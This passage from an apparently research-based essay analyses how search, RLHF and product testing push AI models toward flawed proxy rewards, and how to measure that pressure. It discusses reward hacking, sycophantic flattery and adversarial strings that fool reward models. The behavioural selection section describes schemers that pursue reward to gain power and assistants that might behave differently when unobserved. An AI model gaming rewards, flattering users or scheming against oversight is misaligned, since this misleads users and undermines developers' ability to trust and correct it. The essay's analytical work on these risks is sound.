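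The amount of pressure can also determine whether a behaviour becomes more or less common. Suppose half of a model's answers to a question flatter the user and the other half are honest. The honest answers all score 1, while 99% of the flattering ones score 0 and 1% score 5. Best-of-16 reduces the share of flattering answers from 50% to 8%, because the 16 samples rarely include a flattering answer that scores 5, so an honest answer usually wins. Best-of-1,000 raises the share to 99%. Ideal training reduces it to 40% at λ = 0.5 but raises it to 97% at λ = 2, where the trained model's KL divergence from the original is about 5 nats.

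A company in this position could see search make its assistant more honest, conclude that the reward model was sound, and then make the assistant less honest by training it on that reward model. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible but don't estimate how common they are.

Heavy-tailed errors also make the split between help and flattery uneven. Khalaf and colleagues cite work showing that RLHF can still lead to reward hacking under such errors.

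### Climbing compared with sampling

These formulas treat training as reweighting answers the base model already gives. Actual training follows gradients, and a small experiment suggests this can matter even when the proxy score is the same.

The experimenters used a neural network to generate a random function and treated the function's output as true quality. They then fitted a second network to the true values at 50 points and used it as the proxy. They drew a million random points and moved a copy of each 50 steps uphill on the proxy. Among points with the same proxy score, those that had climbed scored lower on the true function than those drawn at random.

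Picking the best of 100 random points did not cause this damage. The winners were as good as other random points with the same proxy score, as one would expect, because best-of-n uses only the score.

The result reversed when the experimenters fitted the proxy to the slopes of the true function instead of its values. Points reached by climbing the proxy were now better than random points with the same score. This is probably because climbing depends on the proxy's slopes, and a network can match the right values at 50 points while sloping the wrong way between them.

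Engineers who search for better designs have developed a similar remedy. *Learning Surrogates for Offline Black-Box Optimization via Gradient Matching* describes a way to fit a proxy's slopes. In a test on a standard mathematical function, the method estimated slopes better than ordinary fitting did, and its advantage grew with distance from the training data.

This would be harder to do for an assistant, because people's comparisons of two quite different answers reveal little about slopes. Comparisons between an answer and a slightly edited copy would reveal more. The experiment is also only a loose analogy for training a language model, because it moved points across a random function and never changed the weights of a model that writes answers. It does show that neither climbing nor sampling is always safer at a given score.

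The shape of the proxy's errors also matters. Climbing the score in small steps easily finds an error that grows gradually, such as a preference for longer or more flattering answers, because each step raises the score. It may miss an odd string of symbols that scores well only when complete, but a large enough sample could contain that string. Reinforcement learning samples answers and then follows a gradient, so it combines both methods. This may be why GRPO could find the nonsensical symbols in the conciseness experiment and then make them common.

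Search has an added advantage when each draft gathers different information. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that WebGPT did better with best-of-64 than with reinforcement learning, and suggests this may be partly because the 64 attempts visited many more websites. The reward model was then choosing among answers based on different evidence, not just different wordings.

### The behavioural selection model

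Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model of December 2025 offers another way to describe these pressures, starting from what goes on inside the AI instead of from the process that scores it. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, restates the central question as which "cognitive patterns" lead to the training behaviour that most causes those patterns to be selected. A cognitive pattern is, roughly, a motive or rule that drives some of the model's behaviour. The patterns that contribute most to their own selection are the most likely to influence what the model does after release.

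The post describes three kinds of pattern that could succeed. A fitness-seeker wants selection or something close to it, such as a high reward. A schemer has a different long-term goal and seeks selection to gain the power to achieve it. A kludge is a collection of narrower aims that happened to earn reward in training, such as pleasing the user or making a program pass its tests.

At their best, all three would behave identically in training, so we can't tell them apart by their score. They could still behave very differently later. An assistant that flatters users because it wants high ratings might stop when it can tell that nobody will rate the conversation, or it might find more drastic ways to get high ratings. An assistant that praises users out of habit would probably carry on as before. The help-and-flattery example gives both assistants the same number for flattery, so it can't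 be used to predict this difference.

The behavioural selection model is less suited, however, to explaining differences between the three processes. Best-of-n doesn't select cognitive patterns, because it doesn't change the weights. Product testing does select them, but from few candidates. The claim that successful patterns behave alike depends on selection having found the best behaviour and, according to a footnote to the post, on there being only one. Choosing among five versions will rarely come close to finding the best behaviour. The behavioural selection model is therefore most useful for long, intensive training.

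The follow-up post also concedes that the model leaves out the effects of an AI's own reflection on its motives, which might matter most. It says motives will probably keep changing after release, particularly if AI systems gain better memory and more ways to communicate with each other. It argues that culture explains much about humans that selection in the ancestral environment does not.

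## How can the amount of pressure be measured?

No single number captures how hard a process pushes an assistant towards a proxy. Different measures track how rare the result was, how far the whole distribution moved, how much more likely any one answer became, how much the score rose, or how much of that rise was real improvement. They can therefore rank the same processes differently.

### How rare is a result this good?

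In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure that needs only a ranking of outcomes. It is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outcomes divided by the number at least as good as the one achieved. If an assistant gives the second-best of eight possible answers, two of the eight are at least as good, so the measure is log₂(8/2), or 2 bits.

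An assistant gives some answers far more often than others, so counting the possible answers that are at least as good doesn't show how unlikely such a result was. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of proposed measures, instead uses the probability of doing at least as well by default. If the default is the base model, an answer at the 90th percentile of its answers represents 3.3 bits of optimisation, because the base model does at least that well one time in ten (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3).

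Averaging the bits over many answers gives a figure for a whole process. A model with no selection still averages 1.44 bits, because some random draws are lucky. The best of 16 drafts averages 4.88 bits, so selection adds 3.43 bits.

These bits measure how unlikely an answer was by default, not how good it is. A correct answer counts as 0.01 bits for a strong model that is right 99% of the time, but 10 bits for a weak model that is right once in a thousand attempts. One commenter on the review illustrates the problem with two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but the first counts as vastly more bits. The same commenter notes that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and considers the choice of default distribution "the entire problem". For search the choice is fairly easy, because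 the developer can sample the base model. For product testing the default could be the old version, a random candidate or an untuned model.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that his measure leaves out the number of trials. Another commenter distinguished power, which shows in the outcome, from effort, which depends on how the search works. For example, an assistant that drafts the same reply a thousand times has used a lot of effort but gained nothing over a single draft.

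A ranking also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. To account for this, the review proposes a measure based on the share of default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, with utility measured relative to the worst outcome. If three equally likely answers are worth 0, 9 and 10, the best scores log₂(19/10) = 0.93 bits. The middle one scores zero, and would still score zero if it were worth 1. This defeats the measure's purpose, which was to give a second-best answer more credit the closer it came to the best.

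The review itself points out a defect in the score, which is its sensitivity to the worst outcome. Adding an impossible answer worth −1,000 to the list changes the scores, although the assistant behaves exactly as before. According to the review, such an addition can make the score arbitrarily low, but in this example it raises the best answer's score to 1.58 bits, about what the plain ranking gives.

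Another proposal, by John Wentworth, translates utilities into probabilities. The review shows that one extra bit on this measure equals one extra unit of expected utility, so doubling every utility doubles the measured optimisation. This is a serious fault because utilities have no natural unit. The review does not find a measure that uses utilities and avoids these problems.

### How far did the answers move?

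OpenAI describes the KL divergence as measuring "how much optimization we have done". For choosing the best of 16 drafts, the divergence is at most 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits. It includes every change in the answers, even changes unrelated to the proxy, so it is a poor measure for comparing training with search.

Another measure of pressure is the largest factor by which any answer's probability rises. It gives a stronger guarantee than KL divergence, because if no answer becomes more than 16 times as likely, no kind of harmful answer does either. But a single unimportant answer can make the factor very large. Suppose training raises the probability of a harmless phrase from one in a billion to one in a thousand and leaves other answers almost unchanged. The largest factor is a million, while the KL divergence is 0.013 nats. The factor is also harder to estimate, because a modest sample may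 miss the answer that changed most.

The table compares these measures. The first column subtracts the 1.44 bits of a random draw, and the last row assumes that the rare phrase has the highest score of all.

| Process | Rarity of the result | KL divergence | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answer from the top fifth | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 5 |
| Best of 5 drafts | 1.85 bits | 1.17 bits | 5 |
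| Best of 16 drafts | 3.43 bits | 2.65 bits | 16 |
| Rare phrase raised to one answer in 1,000 | 0.03 bits | 0.02 bits | 1,000,000 |

### How much did the score rise, and was the rise real?

Gao and colleagues suggest the rise in proxy score as another possible measure of optimisation, because the process directly pursues that score. However, its units are arbitrary. Adding a constant to every score a reward model gives leaves its ranking of responses unchanged, so "two points higher" means nothing until someone fixes the zero and the scale. Gao and colleagues set the starting model's average to zero for each reward model and rescaled the scores before comparing them. They also failed to find a formula that fitted the rise in proxy score well, although the gold score followed one closely.

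A score with a ceiling is also misleading, because once a program passes all its tests, further pressure can change the program without raising the score.

Some researchers calculate the pressure from the training settings instead. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* defines it as λ = e^(−α), where α is the strength of the term that keeps behaviour varied. This measure conveniently ranges from 0 to 1, but the actual pressure at a given λ also depends on the scale of the reward. If λ is 0.25, doubling every reward has the same effect as raising λ to 0.5.

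To find out whether users gained, which none of this shows, a developer needs the gap between the proxy score and the gold score, with both starting at zero. This gap measures how far the proxy overstated the improvement. If the proxy score rises by 2 and the gold score by 1, the gap is 1. The gap can widen while answers are still getting better, and ordinary noise in the scores is enough to widen it.

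Gao and colleagues propose a way to separate this mild part of the gap between proxy and gold scores from the rest. In their experiment, proxy scores rose roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence. They therefore attribute the difference between the proxy score's slope and the gold score's initial slope, α, to noise. The gap was almost the same for their two sizes of answering model, so the larger model did not exploit the proxy more.

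*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* measures only the damage optimisation causes. Its "normalised drop height" is the true reward lost between the peak and full optimisation, on a scale where the worst possible behaviour scores 0 and the best scores 1. If true reward peaks at 0.8 and ends at 0.6, the drop is 0.2. True reward dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 data points from small artificial worlds, such as grids with a cliff along one edge. Three other, more complicated measures correlated strongly with this one.

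The gap and the drop depend on the proxy as well as on the pressure. A perfect proxy produces neither, however strong the pressure. Both measures also need gold scores, which take time or money to collect, though for search a developer can reuse one set to estimate quality at many values of n. OpenAI describes an estimate that considers every group of n drafts from a larger pool. With four drafts and n = 2, there are six pairs. The draft the proxy ranks highest is chosen from three of them, the second from two, the third from one and the last from none, so the estimate weights their gold scores by 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0. The same method can use a thousand drafts with gold scores to estimate quality at n = 2, 20 and 200.

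### Does an A/B test supply only one bit?

One estimate is that A/B testing applies one bit of optimisation per proposed update, because each update either ships or doesn't. This is correct as an upper limit on the information in a yes-or-no decision, but the decision carries a full bit only if half the proposals ship. If one in five ships, it carries 0.72 bits on average.

The ceiling applies to proposals, but users only see the changes that ship. If a company ships the best fifth of its proposals, each shipped change represents log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of selection, or 6.64 bits if it ships only the best 1%. A company that ships 50 changes out of 250 proposals has therefore applied at most 116 bits of selection.

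Best-of-16 supplies up to 2.65 bits per answer, so it would pass the total for fifty product changes after 44 answers, which a busy service delivers in a fraction of a second. Search would not by then have shaped the assistant more than those changes had.

The totals count selection among different things. Choosing a draft affects only one answer, while choosing a product change affects every later conversation. Yudkowsky noticed a similar ambiguity in the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers optimised it once, but it had to optimise each game separately.

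One bit of selection also produces a larger improvement when the candidates differ more. Keeping the better half of a normally distributed set raises its average by 0.8 standard deviations, so the gain is tiny for near-identical drafts and large for very different versions. A small amount of information can also control a much larger amount. If a channel carries a million bits but opens only for a 50-bit password, a sender who knows the password can transmit all million bits, while one who has to guess can expect to transmit almost nothing.

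The figure of 116 bits is an overestimate because the tests are noisy. If random errors vary as much as the true effects, and both are normally distributed, picking the top fifth by measured effect applies 2.32 bits of selection on measured effect but only 0.78 bits on true effect. Fifty such changes then total 39 bits. Many real tests are noisier. On Bing, a test shows the correct sign of a typical idea's effect only about 55% of the time, so a yes-or-no result carries 0.007 bits of information about that sign.

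Successive changes can also undo each other. If a team adds follow-up questions in March and removes them in June after users tire of them, the total rises by 4.64 bits even though the assistant is back where it started. Adding up the bits makes sense only if each choice concerns a separate aspect of the product.

### Choosing among five versions

For product testing, the KL divergence depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a company draws five versions independently from its usual training recipes and releases the one with the best test result. The natural comparison is with releasing a single version drawn from the same recipes. The best-of-n formula, which Beirami and colleagues proved to be an upper bound, limits the shift in which version comes out to

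ln 5 − 4/5 = 0.81 nats.

The test affects later conversations only through the version it picks. If two procedures differ only in how they choose a version, the resulting conversations can't diverge more than the choices do. The limit of 0.81 nats therefore applies to all later conversations combined. In run-time search, the divergence grows with every answer, and the total for a thousand independent best-of-16 answers can reach about 1,800 nats.

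The factor limit also applies to choosing between product versions. If one version in a hundred would eventually do serious harm, a company that tests five versions and launches one will launch a harmful version at most 5% of the time, however bad its metric is. But when it does, every user gets that version.

If the five versions already exist, the fairer baseline is a random pick among them. A clear winner would have a one-in-five chance of being picked at random, so the shift can reach ln 5 = 1.61 nats. This is higher than the figure for the first baseline because that baseline also averages over which five versions the company happens to train.

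Neither limit applies to the distance from the old product. Suppose the old assistant ended one answer in a thousand with a follow-up question, and all five new versions always do. The winner will then differ from the old assistant by at least ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats per answer, and none of that difference comes from the test. Similarly, training on users' ratings had already changed the model in ChatGPT's April 2025 update. A company that counts only the versions it tested leaves out this earlier pressure.

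### Why a small divergence can hide a large change

The KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small while a few extreme answers become much more common. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if proxy scores are heavy-tailed, a model can have an arbitrarily high average proxy score and still have an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. Scores are heavy-tailed when the probability of extreme scores falls more slowly than any exponential.

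Their construction makes very high-scoring answers slightly more common. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, for t of at least 1. The table shows two ways to raise the average score by 15 points:

| Answers made more common | Old probability | New probability | KL divergence | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 10 million |
| Scores above 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10 trillion |

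Going further into the tail gives the same gain for a smaller divergence. The divergence needed to make an answer more common depends on the logarithm of its rarity, which grows slowly here, while the gain grows with the score itself. The largest factor by which any answer becomes more common rises as the divergence falls, so it can serve as a warning. With normally distributed scores, a shift of 0.15 nats could raise the average by at most 0.55 standard deviations, but in the table it raises the average by 17 standard deviations.

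*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that the square-root limit on gains from normally distributed scores also holds for scores with lighter tails. For somewhat heavier tails, the bound includes a term proportional to the divergence.

Kwa and colleagues' result mainly concerns a worthless gain, in which the proxy score soars while true quality ends up no better than the base model's. If true quality has light tails, a small KL divergence also keeps its average near the starting level. But the same mathematics applies to harm. If a few answers do enormous harm, a tiny shift towards them can raise average harm by any amount, and a developer who monitors only the average KL divergence would see no cause for concern.

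The problem isn't limited to KL. Kwa and colleagues also study a process that keeps only answers scoring above a threshold, which is closer to search and product testing. Its outcome depends on the tails of the proxy's errors, as it does for best-of-n with many drafts.

Real reward models may not be heavy-tailed. The team examined two, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, which has 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to interpret. The team also used an attack algorithm to look for strings that Starling greatly overrated. The highest-scoring string it found was only about 2 points above the average. The Llama model was so unlikely to write this string that using it in 1% of answers would take 13 nats, and doing so would raise the average score by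 about 0.02. However, there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, too many to search them all, so there may be some that Starling overrates more.

If the errors are light-tailed, heavy tails can't explain why quality fell in Gao's experiment. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause is that errors depend on quality, because whatever makes a reward model overrate an answer may also make the answer bad. In that case, light tails do little to prevent a fall in quality, even if the errors average zero at every level of quality.

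The theorem shows that bad models with a low KL divergence exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training with an ordinary KL penalty would more likely increase both reward and divergence, which might still improve quality. They are more worried about a fixed cap on the divergence. In their toy model, an AI can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits errors and how extreme those errors are. Once its score is high, the best way to raise it further within the cap is to give up quality for more extreme errors.

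Capping the reward would prevent this, but a cap can make the reward a worse measure of the target. For example, once a stock-trading agent's losses reach the cap, further losses don't lower its reward. Other proposals replace the KL divergence with a measure that is more sensitive to rare answers. The Rényi divergences range from KL to the logarithm of the largest factor. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that limiting a Rényi divergence keeps the proxy score from growing without bound for a certain class of distributions. This class includes some with heavy tails, but not power laws like the one in the table.

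*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the chi-squared divergence, which is the average factor by which delivered answers have become more likely, minus one. It is about 7 for best-of-16 and about 1,000 for the rare phrase that changed KL by only 0.013 nats. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, limiting this divergence during training improves true reward. In benchmark environments designed to elicit reward hacking, this method often achieved more true reward than a KL penalty and was less sensitive to the penalty's strength.

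### How selective can a developer afford to be?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how well a measure tracks the goal among the candidates that score highest on it. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is an independent error, and calculate the correlation between M and G within the top fraction α of scores. They call it weak Goodhart when this correlation falls to zero, making further selection useless, and strong Goodhart when it becomes negative, making further selection harmful.

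The result depends on the errors' tail far more than on the overall correlation. Suppose M and G have a correlation of 0.99. If goal and errors are both normal, the measure stays useful until the developer picks roughly the best one in 50 billion. If the goal has an upper limit and the errors follow a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang advise against selecting fewer than the top 14%. Their rule of thumb for that case is

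α ≥ √(1/ρ² − 1),

where ρ is the overall correlation. At ρ = 0.9 a developer should keep about half the candidates.

By this rule, shipping one proposal in five would require a correlation of 0.98 between the metric and what users need, and picking the top sixteenth would require 0.998. Nobody has shown that retention tracks helpfulness nearly that well. The rule is only a rough guide because it omits a constant that depends on the tail. For the power law in the paper's illustration, that constant is 2.2, which would make the safe fraction even larger.

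The outcome can be much worse if the errors depend on the quality being measured. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but have the heaviest tails where quality is worst. In this case, as the score required for selection rises, the average quality of what is selected falls without limit. They also suggest that a system could create heavy-tailed errors through feedback if it changes its users' preferences, and that tests on fixed data would miss this.

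### What a developer could record

Outsiders can't reconstruct most of these numbers after a release, but a developer could record the necessary data while choosing between candidates. The most basic figure to record is the number of candidates, including those that staff discarded before any user saw them, because it limits how much selection can happen at each stage. Chai published how many drafts its search used and how many reward models it compared in its 30-day test. Meta described 15 generations of its companion model, but outside researchers counted the 27 versions it tested privately on Chatbot Arena. Public accounts of ChatGPT's April 2025 update say only that engineers built many versions and tested a handful.

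The pass rate at each stage gives the bits of selection directly. Pass rates are available for ordinary web products at Microsoft and Airbnb. For assistants, the nearest equivalent is Meta's report that seven of its eight deployed versions had positive results. Even if Meta had discarded the failure, a pass rate of seven in eight would be only 0.19 bits per accepted version. Most of the pressure on those characters must therefore have acted earlier, through the reward models, the training data and the tests that helped choose them.

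A record should also include how often staff checked the results and how many metrics they consulted. With 20 independent metrics and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, a change that does nothing has a 64% chance of looking significant on at least one. Yudkowsky gives a related warning about his own measure. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has about a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, so its rarity shows optimisation only if we knew beforehand which sequence someone wanted. A team that picks its success metric after seeing the data can claim bits of selection that it never applied. Chai and Meta published how long their tests ran, which makes it harder to stop a test at a lucky moment, but no developer of an assistant seems to have published how often staff checked the results or how many metrics they consulted.

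The last item is a held-out measure that never influences a choice. For an assistant, this could be a careful review of randomly chosen conversations, or a survey of users months later about whether the assistant had served them well. Anthropic came close when it reported how Claude's methods for fixing alignment failures performed on benchmarks withheld from the research loop, but it was testing methods rather than successive releases. Meta's team had good reason to start judging new versions by the gap between internal and public conversations, but once it did, the gap was no longer a held-out measure.

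When a developer acts on a held-out result, the measure is no longer fully held out. Blocking a harmful release matters more than keeping the measure clean, so the developer should still act, but should record each decision the measure affects and have a replacement ready.
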